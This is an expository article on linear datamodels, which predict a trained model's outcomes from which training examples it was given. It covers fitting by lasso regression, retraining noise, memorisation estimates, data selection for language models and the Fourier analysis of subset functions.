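# Linear approximations of training outcomes as functions of training-data subsets

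## What does it mean to predict a training outcome from the choice of data?

A linear approximation of a training outcome is a formula that predicts one measurement on a trained machine-learning model from the list of examples in its training set. It has a constant and one fixed number per example, and its prediction is the constant plus the numbers for the examples included in the training set. These formulas are part of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its data. People use attribution to explain single predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, value data and decide which data to keep. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) gave the linear formula its current form.

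CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and ship, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose we train a ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, using only 25,000 of the training images, chosen at random. This takes 17 seconds on one graphics processor with the optimised code that Ilyas and colleagues used. Given a test image, such as a photograph of a cat, the trained network returns ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If "cat" gets 7.0 and the runner-up, "dog", gets 5.5, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means that the network classifies the image correctly.

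If we train a new network on another random half of the 50,000 images, its margin on the same cat will be somewhat different. The architecture, training recipe and test image haven't changed, so, ignoring the randomness of training for now, the margin is a function of which images we drew.

### The inclusion vector and the outcome function

We number the training examples in the pool from 1 to N. The inclusion vector z is a list of N zeros and ones, with z_i = 1 if example i is in the subset and z_i = 0 if it is not. In a pool of five examples, z = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) stands for the training set made of examples 1, 4 and 5. The outcome function f takes an inclusion vector and returns one number measured on the model that results from training on that subset. Here the number is the margin on one particular cat image, and each test image has its own f. The number could also be the loss on a sentence,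 or a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues preferred the margin to the 0-or-1 score because that score doesn't reflect how confident the model is.

Researchers commonly draw random subsets in one of two ways. Either each example is included independently with probability p, or every subset has the same size, a fixed fraction α of the pool. Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed fraction. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used independent draws, which make the mathematics much cleaner, and treated the two methods as the same setting. This is nearly right for a large pool. With N = 50,000 and p = 1/2, the subset size varies around 25,000 with a standard deviation of about 112. With α = 1/2, the size is always 25,000, but the examples are slightly dependent, because including one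 image lowers the probability of including any other given image from 0.5 to 0.49999.

A linear function of z has the form

g(z) = θ_0 + θ_1 z_1 + θ_2 z_2 + … + θ_N z_N.

The coefficient θ_i is the predicted change in the outcome when example i joins the training set, and it is the same change whatever else the training set contains. The predicted effect of removing a whole group of examples is therefore minus the sum of their coefficients. (With subsets of one fixed size there is a small catch. The z_i always add up to αN, so one can add 1 to every coefficient, subtract αN from the constant and leave every prediction as it was. Only differences between coefficients then have a meaning, unless some further condition, such as a penalty on large coefficients, singles out one solution.)

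The function g depends only on which examples are in the training set, not on their pixels or labels. It therefore cannot predict the outcome of training on an image from outside the pool, or on an image in the pool whose label has changed. Two copies of the same photograph are separate coordinates, each with its own coefficient. "Linear" describes only how g depends on the presence of each example; the network is still nonlinear in its inputs and weights.

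A surrogate function is a simple function that stands in for a complicated one. Surrogates are also used to interpret trained networks, where a simple model approximates how a fixed network's output changes with the pixels of one input. Here, the surrogate approximates how the output on a fixed input changes with the training set. Ilyas and colleagues point out an advantage of varying the training set, since leaving out a training example is a clear operation, while it is much less clear what it means to leave out a pixel.

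A toy example shows how a linear surrogate can err and why the inclusion probability p matters. Suppose the pool contains two nearly identical photographs of the test cat, and the outcome is 1 if the training set includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. At p = 1/2, adding the first photograph changes the outcome only when the second is absent, which is half the time. The linear function with the smallest average squared error gives each photograph a coefficient of 0.5, with a constant of 0.25. It predicts 0.25 for neither photograph, 0.75 for one and 1.25 for both, while the true outcomes are 0, 1 and 1, so it is always off by 0.25. At p = 0.9, the second photograph is usually present, and the best coefficient for each drops to 0.1. The coefficients therefore depend on how the subsets are drawn as well as on the outcome function. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect with real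 images. For some test images, coefficients fitted at α = 10% identified a set of near-duplicates that coefficients fitted at α = 50% missed, but for others the larger fraction worked better.

### Training randomness

Training twice on the same 25,000 images does not produce the same network. The starting weights and the order of the images are random, and many recipes add further randomness, such as randomly distorting the images or switching off parts of the network. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines most of these choices. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) shows that, because of this randomness, even the true effect of one training example, measured by retraining without it, varies from run to run.

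So the outcome depends on the seed s as well as on z, and it helps to split it in two:

f(z, s) = f(z) + ε(z, s).

The first term, f(z), is the average outcome over all seeds. The second is retraining noise, which averages to zero for every subset. Unless a seed is given, "the outcome function" means the average. One estimates this average by training on the same subset repeatedly with different seeds. Saunshi and colleagues suggest 10 to 50 trainings per subset, and Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each subset they used to test predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates that the variance of the noise on CIFAR-10 is about 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of subset, though the ratio is well below one for two language tasks.

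Averaging the outcome over seeds is a choice, and it can hide how the training data affects the spread between models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing one model at random from a distribution determined by the training set. In a small curve-fitting problem, the training point whose removal most changed this distribution was not the one whose removal most shifted the average prediction. Removing it moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply with one another, so an average-based f would rank it low. The spread between seeds is also a number that depends on z, so it can be used as the outcome in the same framework.

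There are really two questions that one might ask about the cat. Would networks trained in this way recognise it less well, on average, if image 17 were missing from the pool? That is a question about a learning procedure, and f(z) answers it. Or: would this network, the one now on the disk, have recognised it less well if image 17 had been missing from its training set? That is a question about a single model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise. For any predictor g, the expected squared error against one fresh training run is

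E[(g(z) − f(z, s))²] = (g(z) − f(z))² + E[ε(z, s)²].

Better coefficients, or a better kind of function, can shrink only the first term. The second term remains for any function of z, because two runs on the same z give different outcomes and the function returns one number for both. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the outcome depends only on z. "This network without image 17" then refers to one specific network, the one produced by repeating the run with the same seed but without that image.

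Predicting the output of a single trained model is harder than predicting f(z), the average over seeds. Perfect predictions for every seed could be averaged to get f(z), but knowing f(z) perfectly would not tell us how any particular network behaves. People who ask why a model did something often mean that particular model, and an answer about the training procedure can be quite wrong about it if the noise between seeds is as large as it is on CIFAR-10.

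### Attribution as prediction

A counterfactual training set is one that could have been used for training but wasn't, such as the pool without image 17, the pool without its ginger cats, or a random half of the pool. Data attribution, as used here, means predicting what training on such sets would have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom define it as constructing an explicit function that is fast to compute and approximates f. Other definitions are looser. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes any study of the relation between data and predictions, and treats "predictive data attribution" as one purpose among several. An advantage of the narrow definition is that retraining on the counterfactual set can show a prediction to be wrong.

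It also separates the target from the method. The target is f, a property of the training procedure, and the coefficients θ_i are an attempt to summarise it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) presents this separation as a major lesson of recent work, because a calculation can estimate a different quantity from the one its users intended.

Predicting a training outcome is different from finding training examples that resemble the test example, though the two overlap. When Ilyas and colleagues inspected the images with the largest positive or negative coefficients, these mostly resembled the test image. The positive ones tended to come from its own class and the negative ones from other classes. But a training example's resemblance to the test example is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that score training examples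 by their similarity to the test example inside the network. Such methods often find convincing-looking examples, but their scores were of hardly any use for predicting the results of retraining.

Language models give a sharper instance, because there one can say exactly what the "right" training text would be. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compares passages that state a fact with passages that make a model more likely to state it. Further training on passages that do contain the fact raised its probability much less than further training on the passages that an influence-based method selected, many of which did not contain it. The gap narrowed for larger models with more training behind them, without closing. (The paper reserves the word "attribution" for finding the passages that state the fact and uses "influence" for the causal effect,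 so its "attribution" is not the predictive kind.)

### Why a linear function is a surprising candidate

Specifying an arbitrary function on inclusion vectors takes a separate value for each of the 2^N subsets, and for CIFAR-10, 2^N has more than 15,000 digits. A linear function has only N + 1 parameters, here 50,001. One would expect it to predict the margin badly, because the margin results from hundreds of steps of a nonlinear optimisation, each starting where the last one ended. The toy case of the two photographs also suggests that redundancy alone should make a simple sum inaccurate.

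A linear formula often predicts well. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the linear predictions of Ilyas and colleagues had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins. Pooling many test images can inflate that figure, because easy images have higher margins than hard ones whatever the subset, but the relation also held within the individual test images that they plotted. Linear formulas can work for single models too, at least when the subset is close to the full pool. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training data, repeated the run with the same seed, and predicted the resulting losses with rank correlations of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model. Their predictions got worse as the deletions grew towards 20%.

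This evidence doesn't show that f is linear, because it concerns typical random subsets or small random deletions. A linear function can fit those closely and still fail on some carefully chosen subset among the 2^N. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that they had "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to work, and they left why it does as an open question.

There are three main ways to obtain the coefficients θ_i. The first trains models on many random subsets, records the outcomes and fits the coefficients by linear regression. The second estimates each example's average influence, the mean change in the outcome when that example is added to a random choice of the others. The estimate is the mean outcome over subsets that contain the example minus the mean outcome over subsets that lack it. The third starts from a model trained on the whole pool, computes how fast the outcome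 would change if one example's weight in the training loss were slightly reduced, and extrapolates linearly to zero weight. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) places these methods in separate families, called simulators, weighted marginal contributions and influence functions, respectively. The first two usually require thousands of trained models. The third may need only one or a handful, but the derivative is hard to compute in deep networks, and most methods only approximate it.

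## How is a linear function fitted to training outcomes, and how well does it predict them?

To find the coefficients by regression, one trains many networks and treats each as a single data point. The input is the inclusion vector z, and the target is that network's margin on the test image. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted function a linear datamodel. They fitted datamodels for CIFAR-10 and for Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, from which they took 21,404 images for training and 3,138 for testing.

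### From random subsets to coefficients

For CIFAR-10 at α = 50%, the procedure starts with a random draw of 25,000 training images. One trains a ResNet-9 on them from scratch, writes down its margin on every image in the dataset along with the list of images it trained on, and discards the network. Ilyas and colleagues repeated this 300,000 times. They held some runs out to choose the settings of the regression and to test the result, and fitted the coefficients to the rest by minimising

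(1/m) Σ_j (θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i z_i^(j) − y_j)² + λ Σ_i |θ_i|.

Here m is the number of runs, z^(j) is the inclusion vector of run j, and y_j is the margin in that run. The first part is ordinary least squares. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by a number λ. Statisticians call the combination the lasso. At the minimum, a coefficient is exactly zero unless making it nonzero reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. Using the penalty therefore assumes that the margin on any one test image depends noticeably on only a small part of the training set.

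The penalty is needed even with 300,000 runs and 50,001 unknowns. When Ilyas and colleagues set λ to zero, the fit to all 300,000 runs predicted new subsets worse than a well-penalised fit to only 10,000. This is because each y_j comes from a single run, and without a penalty the retraining noise in these runs causes small errors in all 50,000 coefficients. By the standard formula for least squares, these errors add about N/(m − N), or 0.2, times the noise variance to the error on new subsets. Vary and colleagues put the noise variance on CIFAR-10 at about 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of subset. If that ratio holds here, the added error is about two-thirds of the variance the linear function is meant to predict.

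The best λ differs between test images, since one image may depend on a few near-duplicates and another on hundreds of ordinary members of its class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore chose λ separately for each image. They tried 100 values spanning a factor of 100, fitted the coefficients at each value with 50,000 runs held back, and kept the value whose coefficients best predicted the held-back runs. They then refitted the coefficients on all the runs with that λ.

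The training runs do not depend on the test image, so one pool of networks can be used for every test image. Each network gives a margin for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, and the 60,000 regressions use the same inclusion vectors and differ only in the column of margins. The table of inclusion vectors takes up about 60 gigabytes, and standard regression software either ran out of memory or did not finish in reasonable time, so Ilyas and colleagues wrote a solver that handles the whole test set in one pass. They point out that sharing the pool has a statistical drawback. A network that happens to do unusually well on one picture of a dog will tend to do well on other pictures of dogs, so the errors in the coefficients for different test images are correlated.

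The target can also be a training image. Suppose we want to know which other images in the pool help a network to recognise image 17. If image 17 is in the subset, the network has seen its correct label during training, so the network's margin on that image is weak evidence of what it learned from the others. The fit therefore uses only the runs that omit image 17, about 150,000 of the 300,000 at α = 50%. Image 17 gets no meaningful coefficient of its own, because z_17 is zero in all of these runs.

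### How well the fitted function predicts

The correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues reported pools all test images, and it compares the predictions with averages over 100 networks per subset. Pooling can inflate the correlation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the average margin varies between test images with a standard deviation of 3, while the margin on any one image varies between subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.4. A predictor that ignored the subset and always returned the image's average margin would reach a correlation of 0.991. The pooled correlation is therefore not enough to show that the coefficients help predict how margins change with the subset. The relation between predictions and margins within single test images is better evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues plotted it for three random images.

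In an appendix, they also report a within-image correlation for a fit to 100,000 runs. Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual margins, averaged over the test images, was 0.320. This measure compares two orderings and is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The 0.320 is far below 0.99, but it appears to compare the predictions with single training runs rather than averages of 100. If the noise variance is 3.4 times the variance due to the subset, even the exact values of f(z) would correlate with single runs at only about 0.48, so 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.67 with the averaged margin. This estimate is crude, because it borrows the noise ratio from another study and treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. Still, it suggests that the function fitted to 100,000 runs captured a good part, but far from all, of the effect that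 the choice of subset has on a typical test image. More runs would improve the fit.

### Removing the images with the largest coefficients

An exhaustive search for the fewest training images whose removal would stop networks recognising the cat is infeasible. With a linear function, the images to remove are simply those with the largest positive coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues used this method on 300 random CIFAR-10 test images. For each, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 images from the full training set, trained 20 networks on what remained, and interpolated to find the number of removals at which the average margin fell below zero.

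The first estimates of how many training images to remove were often too low. Retraining without the estimated number of images made the average margin negative for only 67% of the test images. Enlarging each removal set by a fifth raised this to 92%, and the reported results use the enlarged sets.

For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the pool) was enough, according to the headline figure, though the detailed results put the halfway mark at 250 or fewer. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 removals were enough. When the same search was guided by other scores, including similarity inside the network and two gradient-based measures of influence, it took over 600 removals per image to succeed for a fifth of the test images.

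Changing labels is more effective still. Ilyas and colleagues took the training images with the largest coefficients and relabelled them with the incorrect class that networks already scored highest for the test image. Changing 35 labels was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images. Relabelling has a larger effect than removal because a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" not only stops supporting the right answer but also trains the network towards the wrong one.

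These counts are upper bounds, since some smaller set might have the same effect. They also test only the order of the linear function's coefficients, because the search uses that order to choose sets and retraining to measure their effect. A method that got the order right but the sizes badly wrong would do equally well.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested the sizes of the coefficients. They removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five different ways, and compared the sum of the coefficients with the actual fall in the average margin. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. This again pools different test images, and also sets of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result is still impressive because the coefficients came from training sets with half of the pool for CIFAR-10 and three-quarters of it for FMoW, while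 the test used nearly the whole pool. Removing up to 2,560 images whose coefficients were exactly zero had a negligible effect on the margin, as predicted. The predictions became less precise when the removals grew to 10,240 images, a fifth of the pool, though the correlation stayed high.

### How the size of the subsets changes the coefficients

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 fits with subsets of other sizes, using 1.5 million networks at α = 10%, 750,000 at 20% and 600,000 at 75%. A network trained on a tenth of the data takes about a fifth as long to train as one trained on half, so the 1.5 million runs at 10% took roughly as much computing time as the 300,000 at 50%. Including those for FMoW, they trained about four million networks.

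The two near-identical photographs of the cat had smaller coefficients at a higher inclusion probability, and this effect is much stronger in larger groups of similar images. For example, a very typical test image, such as a plane against a blue sky, might have ten similar planes in the training data. For simplicity, the outcome here is 1 if the training subset includes at least one of the ten and 0 otherwise. If each image is included independently, adding one of these planes changes the outcome only when the other nine are absent. At an inclusion probability of 50%, the other nine are absent in one of 512 subsets on average, so the best coefficient for each plane is about 0.002, and a fit to noisy outcomes would probably fail to detect any of the ten. At 10%, the other nine are absent 39% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.39.

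The opposite may be true of an unusual test image. If networks get it right only when three particular training images are all present, adding one of them matters only when the other two are already in the subset, which happens 1% of the time at an inclusion probability of 10% but 81% of the time at 90%. Small subsets are therefore better for detecting the effect of large groups of interchangeable images, and large subsets for detecting dependence on a few specific ones.

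Ilyas and colleagues reached the same conclusion through a thought experiment and checked it in a simulation. They took 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, some present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half, and used ordinary linear regression in place of the neural network. They fitted linear datamodels with a million subsets, enough to make estimation error negligible, and used them to predict the effect of removing every point that had a given feature. The predictions were best at high α for rare features and at low α for common ones.

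Another reason to be careful with small subsets is that coefficients fitted at α = 10% describe how data affects a much worse classifier than the one people would actually use. ResNet-9 classified 93.0% of the test images correctly after training on all of CIFAR-10, 89.6% after half and 71.6% after a tenth.

### The earlier estimator and the number of retrainings

Before datamodels, Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied memorisation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training networks on random subsets and reusing the same networks for every example. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on the whole set, minus the same probability after training without it. The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example.

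Measuring this directly would mean leaving out each example in turn and retraining until the averages settled. For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that takes about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For every training example i, they split the networks into those that had trained on it and those that had not, and took the difference between the two success rates:

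(fraction correct when z_i = 1) − (fraction correct when z_i = 0).

Each network now contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of runs needed for a given standard error no longer grows with N. But the estimated quantity is slightly different, namely the average effect of adding the example to a random 70% of the data. A larger fraction would bring this quantity closer to the original definition but leave fewer networks trained without a given example.

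Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained 4,000 networks each on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The CIFAR-100 networks were ResNet-50s, according to the study's data page, *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the success rate on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

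Feldman and Zhang did not aim to predict outcomes, but their estimates are closely related to a linear datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues proved that at α = 50%, the differences of averages approach the unpenalised least-squares coefficients, up to a known scale factor, as the number of runs grows. (The Fourier expansion shows why.) With a finite number of runs, however, estimates that are good enough to find strong pairs can be useless for prediction.

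In 4,000 training runs on 70% subsets, about 2,800 runs include a given image and 1,200 omit it. For a test image that half of the networks get right, each estimated influence has a standard error of about 0.017, so a true influence of 0.15 is easy to detect. But a prediction for a new subset sums tens of thousands of these estimates, along with their errors. With 50,000 training images, the total error varies between subsets with a standard deviation of about 1.8, while the predicted quantity is a probability between 0 and 1.

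The within-image comparison by Ilyas and colleagues shows what is needed to improve on this. All rows below are for CIFAR-10, and the last row is the fit described above.

| How the coefficients were obtained | Outcome | Training runs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Correct or not | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | Correct or not | 100,000 | 0.053 |
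| Difference of averages | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| Least squares with ℓ1 penalty | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

Recording the margin instead of just right or wrong helped much more than quadrupling the number of runs. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the networks were always right or always wrong, so the 0-or-1 outcome has no variation to fit, but the margin still varies. Adding the penalty helped further with the same networks, because it removes thousands of small errors from the sum.

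Even so, retraining is the main obstacle to fitting a datamodel. At 17 seconds each, the 300,000 half-size CIFAR-10 runs take 59 days on one graphics processor, or about a week on a machine with eight. This was feasible only because the network was small and the training code very fast. Park and colleagues call the fitted datamodel an "oracle" for data attribution because it predicts well but often takes too much computation to obtain. An accurate fit may need tens or hundreds of thousands of runs.

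On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang tried training most of the network once and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This took far less compute than retraining the whole network, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples and gave much worse estimates of influence. Most of the memorisation evidently happens in the earlier layers, which were trained on every example and then kept fixed.

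### Language models and small stand-ins for large models

Fitting by retraining quickly becomes impractical for language models. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) set out to choose training text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that they divided into about 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A regression on the inclusion of each passage would have 217 million coefficients, and each data point in the regression would require training another language model.

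TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, keeps the linear function but obtains its coefficients differently. It approximates a trained network by a function linear in the network's weights, then uses gradients to calculate how each training example would affect the output. It needs only a few trained models. On the image and language tasks where Park and colleagues compared the two methods, TRAK predicted about as well as fitted datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

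A linear function makes it easy to choose a set of k passages that minimizes the predicted loss on a target task. The method, called DsDM (dataset selection with datamodels), averages each passage's coefficients over a sample of questions from the task and keeps the k passages with the lowest averages.

Engstrom and colleagues tested DsDM by training models with 125 million parameters on the text it selected. On each of four target tasks, these models did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as much computation on randomly chosen text. Two standard methods that select text for its resemblance to the task did not consistently beat random choice. Engstrom and colleagues also used DsDM to select text for three tasks together and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on it. On a broad set of other benchmarks, these models matched models trained on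 randomly chosen text with twice the computation.

Some of the chosen passages look worthless to a human reader. One selected for a reading-comprehension task consists largely of near-identical nonsense sentences about adventurers. The models still improved, which is good evidence that the coefficients contain information about training that resemblance to the task does not. The improvement is weaker evidence that the linear function predicts loss accurately, because the method, like the removal tests, needs only a useful ordering, and an ordering can be useful even if the predicted losses are far from the actual ones.

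To save compute, DsDM also follows the common practice of computing the coefficients on a small model and using the selected data to train a larger one. In a modest test of such transfer, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) used their ResNet-9 coefficients to predict how removing training examples would affect a ResNet-18. The predictions were somewhat worse but still useful. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested transfer across much larger gaps in scale.

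In their first experiment, they trained language models of several sizes on ten different bodies of text, such as Wikipedia or the output of a selection method. They checked whether the text that gave small models a low loss also gave a low loss to models with 760 million parameters. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less computation, generally correlated strongly with those of the large models, though less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The correlation could be high even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. These results suggest that small models can help people choose between whole sources of text, but an experiment with only ten bodies of text, which differ in obvious ways, provides little evidence about the coefficients of individual examples.

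The same study varied the size of the model that supplied the coefficients for DsDM. The benefit to the 760-million-parameter model did not drop until the smaller model used about four times less computation, a much smaller factor than 175.

In the most direct test of individual coefficients, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK coefficients on image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict how the widest network would respond to random changes in its training set. They scored the predictions by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes over random training subsets, averaged over test images. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the coefficients came from networks 1,000 times smaller than the widest one. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

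Coefficients from a small network thus predicted the large network's outcomes nearly as well as coefficients from the large network itself, but neither set predicted them very well. An LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation in the ordering unexplained, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute partly to retraining noise and partly to the weakness of current estimators. They warn that a better estimator might behave differently. If TRAK picks up only the strongest effects, small and large networks could share those and still differ in the many weaker effects that a fit to hundreds of thousands of retrainings would detect.

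## How does a Fourier expansion over subsets describe a training outcome?

Least-squares regression gives every training example a coefficient, even when the outcome is far from linear. To know what these coefficients measure and how much of the outcome they leave out, we need to write out the outcome function f in full. An ordinary Fourier series splits a sound wave into pure tones of different frequencies. Similarly, the Fourier expansion over subsets splits f into a constant and a term for each training example, each pair, each triple, and so on up to the whole pool. Saunshi and colleagues used this expansion to work out exactly which terms a linear datamodel captures.

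Until the last part of this section, each example joins the training set independently with probability p. The running example is again the pair of near-identical cat photographs, where the outcome is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is:

f(z) = z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2.

The product term stops the formula from counting the photographs twice when both are present.

### Centred variables and their products

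The inclusion variable z_i has mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a centred variable,

u_i = (z_i − p) / √(p(1−p)),

which has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 1/2, u_i is +1 for an included example and −1 for an omitted one. At p = 0.9, it is 1/3 for an included example and −3 for an omitted one, because absences are then rare.

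For any set S of examples, let u_S be the product of the u_i over the members of S. The set {1, 4} gives u_1 u_4, and the empty set gives the constant 1. For two sets S and T, the average of u_S u_T over random training subsets is a product of separate averages, one per example, because the examples join independently. An example in both sets contributes the average of u_i², which is 1, and an example in only one contributes the average of u_i, which is 0. So the average of u_S u_T is 1 if S and T are the same set and 0 otherwise. Functions with this property are called orthonormal, and they behave like perpendicular axes of unit length.

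There are 2^N of these products, and an outcome function is a list of 2^N numbers, one for each possible training subset. The axes are therefore exactly enough to describe any such list, and we can write every f in exactly one way as

f(z) = Σ_S c_S u_S(z), with c_S = E[f(z) u_S(z)].

The number c_S is the Fourier coefficient of the set S, and the degree of the term is the number of examples in S. If we square both sides and average, all the cross-terms vanish and Parseval's identity remains:

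E[f(z)²] = Σ_S c_S².

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, and its square is B_0. The other squared coefficients add up to the variance of f, and we can group them by degree into B_1, B_2 and so on.

For the two photographs, substituting z_i = p + σu_i gives

f = [1 − (1−p)²] + (1−p)σ(u_1 + u_2) − σ² u_1 u_2.

At p = 1/2, the constant is 3/4, the coefficients of u_1 and u_2 are both 1/4, and the coefficient of the pair is −1/4. Their squares add up to 3/4, which is the mean of f², since f² is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases and 0 in the fourth. The weight is 1/8 at degree 1 and 1/16 at degree 2, so two-thirds of the variance is at degree 1.

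A real pool has too many coefficients to list. The CIFAR-10 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and even more triples. But the expansion is useful for reasoning because it holds for any f and requires no theory of how networks learn. It also shows that interactions can matter together even when each one is small. If every pair of CIFAR-10 images had a coefficient of 0.00001, the pairs together would give the outcome a standard deviation of 0.35.

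### What the best linear function keeps

A linear function of the z_i is also a linear function of the u_i:

θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i z_i = (θ_0 + p Σ_i θ_i) + Σ_i σθ_i u_i.

Call this function g, and write c_0 for the coefficient of the empty set and c_i for that of the set {i}. Applying Parseval's identity to the difference between f and g gives

E[(f − g)²] = (c_0 − θ_0 − p Σ_i θ_i)² + Σ_i (c_i − σθ_i)² + B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N.

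The choice of θ affects only the first two parts, and both become zero if

θ_i = c_i / √(p(1−p)) and θ_0 = c_0 − p Σ_i θ_i.

Saunshi and colleagues' main theorem about linear datamodels is that the best linear function keeps the Fourier terms of degree 0 and 1, and its mean squared error is the total weight at degree 2 and above. Fitting to single training runs adds the retraining noise to this error but doesn't change the best coefficients.

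Most of this was already known in game theory, where players correspond to training examples and coalitions to training subsets. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, use the same orthonormal products, which they credit to earlier work by Ding and colleagues. They show that, for every k, the best approximation of degree k keeps all the terms up to degree k and drops the rest. Saunshi and colleagues applied the linear case to training data and added the effect of penalties.

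Each θ_i depends only on c_i because the inclusion variables are uncorrelated. In most regressions, adding or removing one variable changes the coefficients of the others. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, observe that the leading coefficients also stay the same if the approximation may use only some of the variables. With enough runs, a fit that uses a hundred chosen images and ignores the other 49,900 would give those hundred the same coefficients as the full fit.

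Adding interaction terms can change the linear coefficients of uncentred variables. In the example of the two photographs, the coefficient of z_1 is 0.5 in the best linear function at p = 1/2, but 1 in the exact formula, which includes the product z_1 z_2. The 1 is the effect of adding the first photograph when the second is absent, while the 0.5 is an average over the cases where the second is present and absent. The coefficients of the centred variables don't change in this way, so they are easier to compare between models of different degrees.

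### Coefficients as average influences

The influence of example i on a particular subset is the outcome with i included minus the outcome with i left out, while the other examples stay as they are. Terms of the expansion that don't involve i cancel. In the others, u_i rises by 1/σ, so the influence is

(1/σ) Σ_{S containing i} c_S u_{S without i}(z).

Averaging over the other examples removes every term except the one for S = {i}, which leaves c_i/σ. This equals θ_i, so the coefficient in the best linear function is exactly the average influence. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for half-size subsets, and Saunshi and colleagues later extended it to every p.

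The average influence of a training example can differ from its influence on every individual training set. Adding the first photograph changes the outcome by 1 − z_2, which is either 1 or 0, so it never changes the outcome by 0.5, the coefficient at p = 1/2. The terms of degree 2 and above describe this variation around the average.

If we draw a random subset and delete example i whenever it is present, the outcome falls by pθ_i on average, not θ_i, because a fraction 1 − p of the subsets don't contain i.

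The same quantity is the mean outcome over subsets that contain i minus the mean outcome over subsets that lack it. When each example is included independently, the other examples have the same distribution in both groups, so only i can account for the difference between the means. This is why Feldman and Zhang's estimator approaches the same coefficients as an unpenalised regression. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, call the two methods "essentially theoretically equivalent" but note that their performance can differ in practice. With finitely many runs, some examples will by chance appear together more often than others, which regression corrects for but a simple difference of means doesn't.

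The error formula also shows that replacing each θ_i with θ′_i, and adjusting the constant to match, raises the mean squared error by p(1−p) Σ_i (θ′_i − θ_i)². Karchmer and colleagues imagine a company that pays people for their data in proportion to these coefficients and halves them all to save money. For the two photographs at p = 1/2, halving raises the error from 1/16 to 3/32. An outsider who measured only the error of 3/32 could not tell whether the company had cheated or the outcome was hard to fit with a linear function. The outsider also needs to know the smallest achievable error, which is the weight at degree 2 and above. Karchmer and colleagues' verification procedure uses estimates of that weight, and the number of retrainings the outsider must do doesn't grow with the size of the pool.

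### What penalties do to the coefficients

In the centred variables, a penalised fit also splits into a separate problem for each example. Suppose we know f exactly and add an ℓ2 penalty, λ Σ_i θ_i², to the mean squared error. Each coefficient becomes

θ_i × p(1−p) / (p(1−p) + λ).

The penalty shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor and leaves their order and ratios unchanged.

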